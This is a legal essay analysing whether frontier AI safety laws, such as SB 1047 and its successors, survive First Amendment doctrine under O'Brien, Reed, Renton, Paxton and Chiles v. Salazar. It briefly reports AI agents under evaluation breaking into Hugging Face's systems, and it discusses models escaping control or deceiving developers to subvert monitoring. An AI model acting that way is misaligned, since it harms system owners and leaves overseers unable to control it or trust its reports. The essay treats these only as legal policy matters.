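Some outputs would do harm through what they communicate, as Texas thought Johnson's burning flag did. Suppose a state required developers to stop their models from producing text that insults a religion or undermines confidence in elections. Believers would feel insulted, and voters would lose confidence, only because they understood the text and responded to it. The state's interest would therefore be related to suppressing expression, and the law would have to survive strict scrutiny however serious the social damage. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not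 (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) consider the free-speech case against SB 1047 weak, but they agree that a court would be right to strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

The enacted frontier laws mostly do not cover harm caused by what a model's output communicates. One exception is theft by false pretence. If a model's output deceives a bank employee, the harm comes from her believing something untrue, which is communicative impact under Ely's test. The state should still win because the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and its lawyers should argue that rather than claim that its interest is unrelated to expression.

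If a model urges a distressed user to attack a crowd, the harm also comes from persuading him. The *Brandenburg* test was designed for such speech, and a state cannot avoid its demanding requirements by describing the crowd's safety as an interest unrelated to expression. Otherwise a government could ban almost any inflammatory speech by pointing to the violence it might inspire.

### Outputs that act without a reader

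O'Brien's test fits best where the output can cause harm without a human reading it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

A state's interest in preventing such intrusions is the same as if a burglar had walked in and changed the settings by hand. The agent's commands to the computer have no communicative impact, because that requires a mind that understands, though a developer could object that the computer receives them much as a person receives a message. Judges in the computer-code cases have usually distinguished what software does from what it tells a reader. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein make the equivalent argument about model weights. They say SB 1047 would have restricted the distribution of weights because of what the weights do.

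That argument is convincing where a model is dangerous because it can break into networks by itself, but less so where the danger is that people will ask it for advice. Banning the distribution of weights because they make a model informative about nerve agents has the same problem as banning the model's answers, since it only moves the state's intervention to an earlier point.

Real incidents will often combine several kinds of output. An agent attacking a company might guess a password, run a program that exploits a software flaw, and send a convincing email asking an employee for access. Only the email works by persuading someone. A court would need evidence about which of these the regulated model can do and which the state was trying to prevent. The flag decisions allow a court to be this specific, since the Court ruled on the Texas statute only as applied to Johnson and based its analysis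 on the facts of his case.

This favours challenges to particular applications of a frontier AI law. A court could apply O'Brien to uphold the duties attached to autonomous crime and loss of control, then consider "expert-level assistance" with weapons separately.

### Instructions that a person reads and follows

Suppose a user with some training asks a model how to make a dangerous virus, and the answer solves a problem that had stopped him. He then makes the virus and people die. The state is ultimately concerned with the physical harm, but that harm would not have happened if he had not understood the answer. Scholars disagree about how much his understanding the answer matters.

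#### The argument from *Renton*

Salib relies on *Renton*, where the city could consider what a cinema showed because it was worried about crime and property values, not the films themselves. A regulator who reads a model's answers is likewise worried about mass death, and would be just as worried if the answer were a diagram or a string of numbers. On this account, she uses an answer's content only to identify dangerous outputs, as the city used the films' content to identify which cinemas attracted crime.

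Powell's point about the cinemas also supports Salib's argument, because a legislature hostile to knowledge about pathogens would hardly have exempted information the public can already find elsewhere.

The wording of *Boos* could also support the view that these duties are unrelated to suppressing expression. O'Connor was describing signs whose impact on their audience was "emotive", and the only harm was to the diplomats' dignity. If a laboratory protocol led to an epidemic, the harm would come from the disease, and the victims would be strangers who never saw the text. Brennan's footnote in *Johnson* at least suggests that the Court may treat physical violence differently from hurt feelings.

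Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also draw a comparison with a ban on open fires in a dry year, which does not violate the First Amendment even though it may stop protesters from burning effigies for months. They apply this to SB 1047, under which a developer might have had to shelve a model because safety testers could induce it to design a new bioweapon. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that shelving a model also blocks its harmless uses, but it does not settle why the model failed the test. An effigy burns the same way whomever it represents, so a fire inspector doesn't need to know who that is, whereas testers have to read a model's answer for its meaning to tell whether it has failed.

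#### Volokh's reply

Eugene Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) examines speech that gives people information they can use to commit crimes, from bomb-making manuals to advice on evading the police. It argues that a law restricting such speech because of the information it conveys is content-based, even if the law also covers conduct and the government sincerely wants only to prevent crime. The harm comes from what the speaker communicates, since a bomb-making manual is dangerous only because readers can learn from it.

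This is hard to answer with *Renton*. An adult cinema may attract crime to its neighbourhood, but that crime has, in O'Connor's phrase, nothing to do with the content of the films, whereas a pathogen protocol is dangerous only because of its content. Renton also let adult cinemas open elsewhere in the city, and Rehnquist relied on that when he classified the ordinance as a rule about place. A model that must refuse a question cannot answer it somewhere else.

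Another reason for Volokh's position is that governments can usually connect speech they dislike to some eventual physical harm. In wartime, for example, a leaflet against the draft might reduce enlistment and so lead to more soldiers' deaths. If such a harm were enough to make the government's interest unrelated to expression, the third condition would hardly ever prevent censorship.

Salib could reply that the leaflet works by persuading its readers, while the protocol equips a reader who has already made up his mind. That distinction is real, and it explains why the pathogen rule seems much less threatening than a ban on leaflets. But courts have not generally given information less protection than opinion. In *Sorrell*, a case about pharmacy records, the Supreme Court said that creating and distributing information is speech. Facts can also be more useful to a political movement than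 arguments, and a government that could suppress any fact likely to help someone break the law would have great power over protesters and reporters.

A description of how a toxin works may interest lawful readers, such as a student, a novelist or an emergency planner, as well as a poisoner, and the developer cannot reliably tell them apart. Volokh gave this a lot of weight, and it is an argument for protecting the text even though one reader may misuse it.

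Volokh would still allow restrictions in a few narrow situations, including speech to a small number of people whom the speaker knows to be likely criminals, speech with almost no lawful use, and information that could contribute to extraordinarily serious harm such as a nuclear or biological attack. The last of these covers the core of the pathogen rule. So Volokh and Salib might both uphold a ban on detailed instructions for a biological weapon, although Salib would apply a form of intermediate scrutiny and Volokh would treat the ban as a content restriction that the severity of the danger can justify.

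The two tests would give different results for milder answers, such as instructions for making rat poison, which Salib wants regulators to treat as a warning sign. O'Brien's test gives a state some room for that kind of precaution, because the state's rule need not be the least restrictive one available. If a restriction must be justified by an extraordinary danger, an answer about rat poison isn't enough. The choice of test could therefore decide how early in a model's development a state may intervene.

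#### What the courts have done with instructions

Lower courts have sometimes favoured the government more than Volokh's theory would suggest. According to Paradis, they have treated rules about instructions as regulations of expressive conduct for at least half a century, but the Supreme Court has never squarely endorsed this practice. A state could rely on those decisions in a trial court, where they may be binding, but a developer would probably argue on appeal that they conflict with *Johnson* and *Eichman*.

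Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein suggest another defence in case a court decides that outputs or weights are expressive. They note that the Supreme Court has long allowed restrictions on speech it considers very dangerous or of little social value, such as speech integral to criminal conduct and speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. They think dangerous capabilities would almost certainly fall into one of those categories. That seems too confident. People who lose such cases have usually known whom they were helping, or at least meant to further a crime, whereas a developer who releases a general-purpose model typically knows nothing about the user who will misuse it. A legislature could meet part of this objection by penalising only developers who knew of the danger and ignored it.

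Volokh has the better argument on the third condition. Brennan's test in *Eichman* was whether the government's interest comes into play only when somebody communicates a message, and the harm a state wants to prevent by restricting a model's written advice arises only through what that advice communicates. The state's best answer is to describe its interest more broadly, as preventing epidemics, which also covers careless laboratories, stolen samples and contaminated food, none of which involve speech. Texas could not make a similar argument about protecting the flag as a symbol. But the breadth of the interest does not change how this particular rule serves it, and judges tend to examine an interest as it applies to the conduct before them. Brennan's unresolved footnote gives a state a respectable argument for O'Brien's test, though it would be unwise to defend the rule on that basis alone.

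#### Whether instructions really add danger

All of this assumes that a model's advice makes a difference, which a state would need to prove. In a randomised trial published in 2026, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little experience laboratory tasks resembling those involved in producing a virus. One group could use chatbots and the other had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the chatbot group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, so the chatbots gave no detectable advantage overall. The chatbot group did somewhat better on several individual steps, but the trial was too small to show whether that was more than luck.

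A developer would use this result as Johnson used the fact that no disturbance occurred when he burned the flag. If beginners with a chatbot fail as often as beginners without one, the developer can say that its model's answers do not involve the state's interest, and that the court should set that interest aside before it reaches O'Brien. The outputs could help participants only through what they communicated, because participants had to read the advice, understand it and carry it out by hand. The trial therefore supports Volokh's description of how the harm would occur, but casts doubt on how large the harm is.

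The state has reasonable answers. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. It also studied beginners, and a model might help a trained biologist more, since she could recognise good advice and act on it. *Renton* also helps the state, even if its theory of secondary effects does not. The city had no adult cinemas to study, and the Court let it rely on Seattle's experience. A legislature could similarly rely on tests by developers and outside evaluators, if those tests bear on the danger its statute addresses.

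The facts may also change which test applies. When a model advises a person at a laboratory bench, any resulting harm depends on the person understanding the advice. If the same model controlled the laboratory's equipment and ordered its own materials, it could cause an epidemic without explaining anything, and the state's interest would resemble its interest in preventing cyberattacks. A state could prepare for both possibilities by having evaluators record whether a dangerous result came from a person following the model's advice or from the model operating tools itself.

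## Checking for content-based classification under Reed v. Town of Gilbert

O'Brien's third condition concerns the government's interest. Since Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), a case about church signs, courts have also examined a law's text for distinctions based on what speech says, and they do this before they consider the government's reasons. A state can therefore lose the benefit of O'Brien's test because of how it worded the statute, even if its purpose is innocent and it convinces a judge that the harm it fears does not come from any message.

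### Gilbert's sign code

The Good News Community Church of Gilbert, Arizona, had no building, so it met in schools and other borrowed places. Its pastor, Clyde Reed, put up signs every weekend to tell people where the next service was. Gilbert prohibited outdoor signs without a permit but exempted 23 categories, according to Michigan State University's *Supreme Court ruling on sign regulation has major implications*. Three of the exemptions mattered in the lawsuit. The UNC School of Government's guide to the case, *Sign Litigation*, gives the limits on political and directional signs.

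| Kind of sign | Largest size | When it could stand |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological: communicating a message or ideas | 20 square feet | Any time |
| Political: designed to influence an election | 32 square feet | Election season |
| Temporary directional: pointing the way to a church service or similar event | 6 square feet | From 12 hours before the event to 1 hour after |

Under Gilbert's sign code, Good News, a church with a 9 a.m. Sunday service, could not put up its signs until 9 p.m. on Saturday. The town cited the church twice for breaking the time limits, and the church sued. The Ninth Circuit classed the code as content-neutral because, as The Volokh Conspiracy explained on the day of the Supreme Court's decision, hostility to a message had not motivated the town.

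In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), all nine justices ruled for the church. Justice Thomas, writing for six of them, separated two inquiries that the Ninth Circuit had merged.

A court first looks at the text of the law, which is content-based if it applies to particular speech because of its topic, idea or message. Thomas gave the example of three signs about John Locke. One gives the time and place of a book club's discussion of Locke, another urges a vote for one of Locke's followers, and the third expresses a view rooted in his theory of government. Gilbert would have applied different limits to each because of its message. Thomas added that a law can also draw this kind of distinction more subtly, by defining speech according to its "function or purpose."

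The court reaches the second inquiry only if the law is neutral on its face. It then asks whether the government can justify the law without reference to the content of the speech, and whether officials adopted it because they disagreed with a message. A law that fails on either ground is content-based despite its neutral wording. The disputes over flags and abortion clinics belong to this second stage, and so would the pathogen rule if a drafter rewrote it to cover "hazardous" models without mentioning information.

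Gilbert's good intentions did not save its code because purpose belongs to the second inquiry, and the code had already failed the first. Thomas read *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, which emphasized purpose, as a case about a law that was neutral on its face. He also worried about who might enforce such a code later. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court victory for free speech*, a post by a group that had filed a brief in the case, quotes his warning that "future government officials may one day wield such statutes to suppress disfavored speech". A compliance officer who disliked the church's teachings could have used the time limits to make its services hard to find. Thomas reasoned that the First Amendment forbids "abridging" speech, and that a law can do that whatever its purpose.

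The town said it wanted to keep its streets attractive and its drivers safe. Neither aim is related to suppressing expression, so both would have met O'Brien's third condition. The Court applied strict scrutiny anyway, and the code failed because it allowed any number of large ideological signs, which was inconsistent with a concern about clutter. A state defending a frontier AI law could have the same problem. Evidence that legislators wanted only to prevent an epidemic may settle the argument over purpose, but it doesn't matter at the first inquiry if the text itself sorts speech by subject.

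Middle Tennessee State University's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* notes that the justices disagreed over how far to take the principle. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Breyer, agreed only with the result. She thought the code failed even "the laugh test", so the Court didn't need a rule as broad as the majority's. She would have reserved strict scrutiny for laws that create a realistic danger of official hostility to ideas. A safety rule about nerve agents would do well under her approach, but trial judges have to apply Justice Thomas's majority opinion.

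### When an official has to read the speech

The Fifth Circuit read *Reed* very broadly in a case about billboards in Austin, Texas. The city prohibited new "off-premises" signs, which advertised something located elsewhere or directed people to another site. Owners of existing off-premises signs could keep them but, unlike owners of on-premises signs, could not convert them to digital displays. In 2017 a billboard company, Reagan National Advertising, applied to digitise some of its billboards, and the city refused. The Fifth Circuit held the rule content-based because an official had to read a sign to know whether it was off-premises.

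That reasoning would have invalidated most safety rules about a model's answers, since an official cannot easily tell whether an answer helps with a weapon without reading it. Five Supreme Court justices rejected it in *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022), and Justice Sotomayor called it "too extreme". Austin's officials read a billboard only to compare its location with that of the thing it advertised, and they treated signs for a restaurant, a candidate and a church alike.

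Her most useful example for AI was solicitation, or asking for money or business. An official has to hear a request to know that it is one, yet the Court has long allowed general limits on soliciting. In 1981 it upheld a Minnesota State Fair rule that limited all sales and requests for funds to assigned places. Members of the Krishna religion could walk the fairgrounds and discuss their faith, but like everyone else they could not ask for donations outside those places. The Court had already said in 1940 that states may regulate the time and manner of solicitation generally. It seems a legislature may regulate speech based on its function, as long as it does not single out a topic.

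Reagan relied on Thomas's phrase "function or purpose" in *Reed*. Sotomayor answered that, under *Reed*, a law is still content based if it replaces an obvious subject-matter distinction with a proxy that "achieves the same result". Gilbert's category of signs "designed to influence the outcome of an election" was a proxy for political signs. Other classifications by function can be content neutral.

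The decision left challengers two arguments. First, a facially neutral restriction may still be content-based if "an impermissible purpose or justification" underlies it, and the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether Austin had one. Second, Sotomayor relied partly on history, and a state regulating frontier models has no comparable tradition to cite. The Court had approved a similar distinction in 1932, Congress had promoted others in the Highway Beautification Act of 1965, and about two-thirds of the states had followed.

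Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. According to a summary from Middle Tennessee State University, he thought Austin was imposing special restrictions on one class of signs. Breyer joined the majority but repeated that *Reed* was wrong. He listed ordinary laws that depend on the content of speech, such as those on securities disclosures, drug labels, workplace safety warnings and New York's rule on signs at petting zoos. He feared that if all of them required strict scrutiny, judges would strike down sensible laws or quietly weaken the test to save them. The second danger is real for AI, because few judges will want to tell a state that it may not guard against nerve agents. But Breyer wrote only for himself, and he retired a few months later.

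### What remains of *Renton*

The city of Renton defined adult cinemas by the sexual content of their films. Under *Reed*'s first inquiry, that is a distinction by topic, so a court would classify the ordinance as content-based without considering the city's concern about crime. In 1986, Justice Rehnquist started with that concern and called the ordinance content-neutral because of it. Justice Thomas held in *Reed* that a court must check whether a law is content-based on its face before it considers the law's purpose.

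*Renton* is nevertheless still law. *Reed* did not overrule it, and lower courts must follow a Supreme Court decision that directly governs a case until the Court itself overrules it. Later in 2015, in a case about a proposed nude-dancing club in Indiana, the Seventh Circuit said it did not read *Reed* as upsetting the established rules for sexually explicit entertainment.

Justice Kennedy had already suggested how *Renton* and *Reed* might coexist. Concurring in the judgment in *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books* (2002), he wrote that ordinances like Renton's were content-based and that the Court should say so. He would still have applied intermediate scrutiny, because cities have a long-standing power over land use and zoning can reduce crime without greatly reducing speech. Thirteen years later he joined Thomas's opinion in *Reed*. On his account, *Renton* is an exception for zoning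 and does not establish that a harmless purpose makes any law content-neutral.

Salib's argument for AI safety laws builds on *Renton* and depends on the wider reading of that case. After *Reed*, it works only if a law's text is first found content-neutral on its face, whatever harm the regulator fears. Salib makes this harder to show by writing that safety laws "will limit what AIs are allowed to 'say'", which a challenger could quote as evidence that the laws are content-based.

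*City of Austin* does not restore the argument either, because Austin's rule applied regardless of what a billboard advertised, while Renton's zoning depended on what a cinema showed. A state can cite Sotomayor's opinion for the point that officials may read an output, but it must then show that they are reading it for something other than its subject matter.

Salib's main claim, that nobody with constitutional rights is speaking when a model answers, doesn't depend on *Renton*. A decision issued after his article may support it better than *Renton* does.

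### The Texas age-verification case

Texas House Bill 1181 applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and obscene for minors under a test adapted from obscenity law. These sites must check that each visitor is an adult, using government identification or records of transactions such as a mortgage. A trade association for the adult industry sued because adults have a constitutional right to see much of this material.

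The statute applies only to sites with certain subject matter, so a site about sport or politics has no duties under it. Yet the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025. Justice Thomas, who had written *Reed*, wrote the majority opinion.

Thomas reasoned that speech that is obscene for minors has no First Amendment protection when the audience is a minor, so a state may keep it from them. That power includes the ordinary means of exercising it, such as requiring proof of age, as states do for alcohol or fireworks. He concluded that adults have no right to reach this material without proving their age. They do have a right to the material itself, and having to show identification burdens that right, but Thomas, citing *O'Brien*, considered the burden incidental to Texas's regulation of unprotected activity.

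Kagan (2025), writing for the three dissenters in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc., et al. v. Paxton, Attorney General of Texas*, thought the case was simple. The law covered speech that the Constitution protects for adults and made it harder to reach because of what it depicted. Under *Reed*, a laudable aim matters only when a court applies strict scrutiny, not when it decides whether strict scrutiny applies. She also thought the burdens were real, since visitors had to reveal their viewing habits to a site that might sell the information or lose it to hackers, and operators had to pay at least $40,000 for every 100,000 checks or risk penalties of $10,000 a day.

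Justice Kagan's discussion of *O'Brien* in her *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* dissent bears most directly on AI. She listed laws the Court had reviewed under that test, which concerned altering draft cards, sleeping in parks, re-entering a military base without permission, and public nudity. Each regulated conduct that is only occasionally expressive. She contrasted these with the Texas law on sexually explicit websites. A state that describes a rule about a model's answers as an incidental burden on speech can expect the same objection.

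She also accused the majority of circular reasoning for building the burden into its definition of adults' right. She counted four earlier cases, about telephone messages, cable channels and (twice) the internet, in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws that restricted adults' access in order to protect children. Her reading of those cases is more natural, but the majority's rule binds the lower courts.

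Under the ruling, a statute can name a subject and still receive intermediate scrutiny, rather than the strict scrutiny *Reed* would require, if the subject marks the boundary of a category of unprotected speech and the burden on protected speech is incidental to enforcing that boundary.

### Whether help with a weapon is unprotected speech

To use *Paxton* for the pathogen rule, a state must start where Thomas did, with speech that the Constitution does not protect for at least some audience. The Court recognises only a few such categories, including incitement, true threats, fraud, obscenity and speech integral to a crime, and is reluctant to add more. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), about videos of animal cruelty, the federal government proposed that courts weigh the value of a kind of speech against its social cost. The Court refused and kept to categories with a long history of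 being unprotected.

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, similarly argues that AI-generated content remains protected despite its harms, because the exceptions for obscenity and fighting words do not fit it well. Mei writes about deepfakes and political falsehoods, which are much less lethal than nerve agents, but under *Stevens* the severity of a harm does not by itself create a new category of unprotected speech.

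Speech integral to a crime is the closest match. A chemist who coaches a friend through making sarin, knowing what the friend intends, is an accomplice. Similarly, a 1999 federal statute punishes people who teach others to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if they intend the teaching to further a violent federal crime or know that the student intends to use it for one. A developer usually has neither that intent nor that knowledge when its model answers a stranger.

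Judges have occasionally restrained publication of dangerous information without calling it unprotected. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He treated the article as speech but found the danger grave enough to justify a restraint. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Such litigation is rare, in part because proving a leak of nuclear secrets in court may require the government to disclose more of them (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

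Detailed help with a weapon therefore seems likely to be unprotected when it goes to somebody the helper knows is planning an attack, and protected in many other cases. The Texas material was similarly unprotected for one audience and protected for another. This similarity would help a state most if the state required developers to verify users, for instance by checking that a person asking for virology protocols works at a recognised laboratory. A scientist could then get the answer by proving who she was, as an adult in Texas can.

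Even in this version, the check would exclude novelists and curious amateurs who have a right to read, because a driving licence shows a person's age but no document shows what he plans to do with a protocol. A rule requiring the model to refuse everybody is further from *Paxton*. By Kagan's account, the majority distinguished the four earlier cases because they involved "outright bans", and a universal refusal looks like one.

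Salib's theory would make the first step much easier. If an output has no protected speaker, regulating outputs means regulating something unprotected, and the burden on people who want to read them is incidental. The adults in *Paxton* were also an audience, not speakers, and the Court still applied only intermediate scrutiny to the burden on them. *Paxton* is a sounder basis for his position than the zoning of cinemas.

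But no appeals court has accepted the premise, and other scholars reject it. According to Salib, Cass Sunstein regards outputs as the speech of the users who prompt them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects text that people use a model to create, but would not treat the model as a speaker or protect its weights. If these scholars are right, a rule about answers to weapons questions directly restricts protected speech, at least when the user has a lawful reason to ask, and *Reed* applies in full. Mark and Scher do, however, expect courts to allow licensing of model releases if the scheme has adequate procedural safeguards.

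Strict scrutiny would not necessarily defeat a safety duty. Kagan wrote that it "need not be a death sentence" for the Texas law, and a state trying to prevent mass deaths has at least as strong an interest as one shielding children from pornography. But the duty would have to be narrower. Salib warns that laws cut down to survive the strictest tests "will deliver far less safety", and his own proposal to act on milder warning signs, such as advice about rat poison, is the kind of provision a court would strike down.

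### Reading the statutory definitions

*Reed* concerns laws that apply to particular speech because of its content, and a definition does not apply to anything until a duty uses it. The three enacted frontier laws require a safety framework from large developers because of their computing power and revenue, whether or not their models can produce information about chemistry. The definition of "catastrophic risk" becomes critical when a duty attaches consequences to a particular output, as SB 1047's ban on release would have done, or as a company's own promise not to deploy a model might.

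The publishing duties, by contrast, are content-based on almost any reading, because the state requires a company to write about a particular topic, catastrophic risk. The outcome then depends on whether the disclosure is commercial speech. In its guide to *Reed*, the UNC School of Government called the decision's effect on the *Central Hudson* test unclear. Sotomayor's opinion in *City of Austin* suggests that the test survived, because she described a rule limited to commercial advertising as subject to intermediate scrutiny "in any event".

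#### "Expert-level assistance" with weapons

The phrase combines a level of skill, a function and a list of four kinds of weapon. A state would emphasise the skill level and the function. Suppose two answers describe the same synthesis, at the same length and in the same tone, but one contains an error that makes it useless. Only the accurate answer is expert-level assistance, although both are on the same topic. Most writing about these weapons falls outside the phrase, including histories of gas attacks, arguments about treaties and novels about terrorists. Gilbert's definition of a political sign, by contrast, in effect covered the subject of elections.

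A state could go further and define the threshold by results. The Active Site trial counted how many beginners completed laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, and an evaluator can count completed tasks without judging any text. A rule based on such a count appears to measure capability.

The developer would answer that accuracy is itself a matter of content. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court treated a law against lying about military medals as a content-based restriction, and that law separated false statements from true ones. The weapons item instead singles out correct statements. Counting completed tasks does not change this, because the beginners succeed only if the model gives them correct information, and a developer would call the count a proxy of the kind Sotomayor described.

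The list of weapons is the bigger problem for the state. The Minnesota State Fair's rule on solicitation was neutral because it covered requests for any cause. The item, by contrast, covers help with a biological weapon but not equally expert help with derailing a train, even if more than 50 people die. Legislators probably chose the list to keep the law modest. A general rule against expert help with any mass killing would restrict more speech, but it would be easier to call neutral on its face.

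If a duty restricts written answers, a court following *Reed* would more likely than not find this item content-based. *City of Austin* reasonably supports the opposite view, especially for outputs that no person reads, such as machine instructions. The state should argue that view but also prepare to meet strict scrutiny.

#### Autonomous crime and loss of control

The item on autonomous crime classifies by effect and circumstance, since it applies only where meaningful human oversight is missing. It may cover a fraudulent email that a model sends by itself, but not the identical email if an employee reviewed and approved it first. Austin's billboard rules worked the same way. A poster for a restaurant was an on-premises sign on the restaurant's own wall and an off-premises sign across town. In both cases the same words can fall on either side of the line, so the law is not classifying by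 the words.

Developers can argue that the item covering extortion and theft by false pretence is content-based, because people usually commit these crimes by speaking and an official has to understand a threat to know that it is one. After *City of Austin*, the need to understand speech does not by itself make a law content-based, and both offences cover threats and lies on any subject. Both are also old crimes within the recognised categories of unprotected speech, so a state has a second defence if a court finds the item content-based.

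Loss of control is an even easier case. The item describes a relationship between a model and the people responsible for it, and a model can escape their control without writing a sentence. The related duty to report a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring is the most contestable part, because an engineer has to compare what the model wrote with what it did to identify deception. But the duty applies whether the model lied about a test score or a deleted file, so it classifies by function, not subject matter, much like a rule on solicitation.

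The casualty and damage thresholds make one other argument implausible. A developer might argue that "control" includes its own rules about what a chatbot may discuss, so that the state would be penalising a model for straying onto a forbidden topic. But a chatbot that ignores an instruction to avoid politics does not cause a billion dollars in damage in any ordinary sense.

#### The exclusion for public information

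The exclusion for information the public can already find elsewhere classifies by availability. The same paragraph on a toxin may count towards a catastrophic risk until a journal publishes it, and then stop counting. A state can say that its officials read the paragraph only to find out whether it is available elsewhere, which is close to what Austin's officials did.

The comparison to Austin is partly right, but the exclusion here applies within a definition that already singles out a subject, which the rule in Austin did not do. If the weapons item is content-based, an exception for familiar information narrows it without making it content-neutral.

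The exclusion also favours old information over new. Alito wrote in *Reed* that limits on a topic favour "those who do not want to disturb the status quo", and a developer could argue that this one does so literally, because it burdens only information that textbooks don't already contain. That argument is weak when the new information is a method of killing people. It is stronger when a model discovers a weakness in a common vaccine, which doctors would urgently need to know about.

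A related objection is that the exclusion favors some speakers over others, because it covers information available from books and websites but not information available only from another AI model. Thomas wrote in *Reed* that a preference among speakers requires strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference about content. But a state can explain this limit without any preference about content, since each developer could otherwise excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's.

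Developers have little to gain from challenging only the public-information exclusion. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political callers showed that an exception for calls collecting government debts made the federal ban on robocalls content-based. The Supreme Court struck down the exception and left the ban in place, so the callers still could not make their calls. If a court did the same with the public-information exclusion, developers would have to assess even information their models repeat from any library.

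## Duties written as conduct rules but triggered by words

A drafter who has read *Reed* can leave out any mention of weapons, information or answers and write a conduct rule instead, such as one forbidding a developer to "supply a hazardous product" or to "materially assist" a mass killing. Such a rule does not sort speech by subject, and people could break it through acts unrelated to expression, such as shipping a toxin. But a developer whose model only answers questions could break it only through the words the model produces.

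The Supreme Court has held several times that a law that mostly covers conduct still regulates speech when it applies to a litigant because of their speech. But appeals courts have let governments regulate computer code for what it does when a machine runs it. A state that wants to treat limits on model outputs as product safety rules has to show that the outputs resemble that code.

### The courthouse jacket and the terrorism statute

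In April 1968, a month before the Court ruled against David O'Brien, Paul Cohen wore a jacket reading "Fuck the Draft" in a Los Angeles courthouse corridor. California convicted him of disturbing the peace and sentenced him to 30 days in jail. People often disturb the peace without expressing anything, for instance by brawling, but the only conduct California could point to was his display of a message. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), Justice Harlan, who had joined the *O'Brien* opinion, wrote for the majority that the conviction rested on speech and that the state could not punish Cohen for the content of his message.

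O'Brien and Cohen both protested the Vietnam draft, but only Cohen won in the Supreme Court. Burning a draft card deprived the government of a card, whatever O'Brien meant by it. Cohen was convicted under a law against offensive conduct, but only the words on his jacket caused offense.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned advice. A federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. Support includes money, weapons, training and "expert advice or assistance". A human rights group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and asked the Court to apply O'Brien's test.

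Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the statute generally regulates conduct, but he refused because these plaintiffs would break it only by communicating, and whether they broke it would depend on what they said. Congress had defined expert advice as advice drawn from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge, so teaching a specific skill was a crime but teaching general knowledge was not.

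That reasoning weakens a state's argument that "expert-level assistance" in the frontier laws refers to a level of skill, not a subject. The terrorism statute's definition of expert advice did not name a subject either, and the Court still held that distinguishing specialised from general knowledge depends on content.

The government won the case anyway, by six votes to three. Roberts deferred to Congress and the executive branch, which had concluded that even peaceful help frees a terrorist group's resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate. He stressed that the statute covered only support given to the group or coordinated with it, so people could still say what they liked about the group independently. He said the Court was not approving a ban on independent speech that happens to benefit terrorists.

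This decision could support a frontier AI law that forbids a developer to give a known terrorist group access to its model. It would give weaker support to a general limit on a model's answers, since a developer that sells the same service to everyone is not coordinating with anybody. But the decision shows that a government can fail to persuade a court to apply O'Brien's test and still win under a stricter one.

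### Colorado's ban on conversion therapy

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, works only by talking and lets clients choose their own goals. Some want to reduce unwanted sexual attractions or feel more at ease with their bodies. In 2019 Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Those who did could be fined, put on probation or stripped of their licence. The law expressly allowed counsellors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing a gender transition.

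Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. Because the ban covered electric shocks as well as conversation, the state said, it mostly dealt with conduct and affected speech only incidentally. The trial court and the federal appeals court agreed and asked only whether the law was rationally related to a legitimate interest, a more lenient standard than O'Brien's. Chiles did not object to the ban on physical methods and challenged the law only as it applied to her conversations.

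Eight justices sided with Chiles in the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, issued on 31 March 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote that her speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality". Otherwise, he reasoned, a government could silence teachers and protesters in the same way, because teaching and protesting are activities too. In his view, *Cohen* and *Humanitarian Law Project* had already rejected Colorado's argument. He also said that *Humanitarian Law Project* applied strict scrutiny, although Roberts had referred only to a standard more demanding than *O'Brien*'s.

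Gorsuch then restated when a burden on speech counts as incidental. A state must show either that its law restricts speech only because the speech is "integrally related to unlawful conduct", as an offer to sell contraband is, or that the law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to the content expressed, as a ban on outdoor fires does when applied to flag burning. Showing that the law mostly addresses conduct is not enough.

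Colorado could show neither. Clients may lawfully try to change their own behaviour, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give them the same advice. The state also stopped Chiles because of what she said. She could help a gay teenager accept his orientation but could not help him try to change it, so the law was viewpoint-based as well as content-based.

Colorado also claimed a long tradition of preventing substandard care, citing medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice suits. Gorsuch replied that the briefs suggested no state had licensed counsellors before 1976, and that licensing has traditionally tested a person's qualifications, not her opinions. Informed-consent rules, he said, accompany a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's agreement. A malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, whereas Colorado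 could punish a counsellor who had injured nobody. He also refused to let the state combine several narrow traditions into one broad power.

Justice Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sotomayor, to say that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". As in *Reed*, she would reserve strict scrutiny for laws that may be suppressing ideas, and she noted that the Court has often reviewed other content-based laws less strictly. She cited *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Court upheld a content-based limit on trademarks without applying strict scrutiny. She thought viewpoint-neutral rules about what doctors and counsellors tell patients might well be treated the same way, but left the question for another case.

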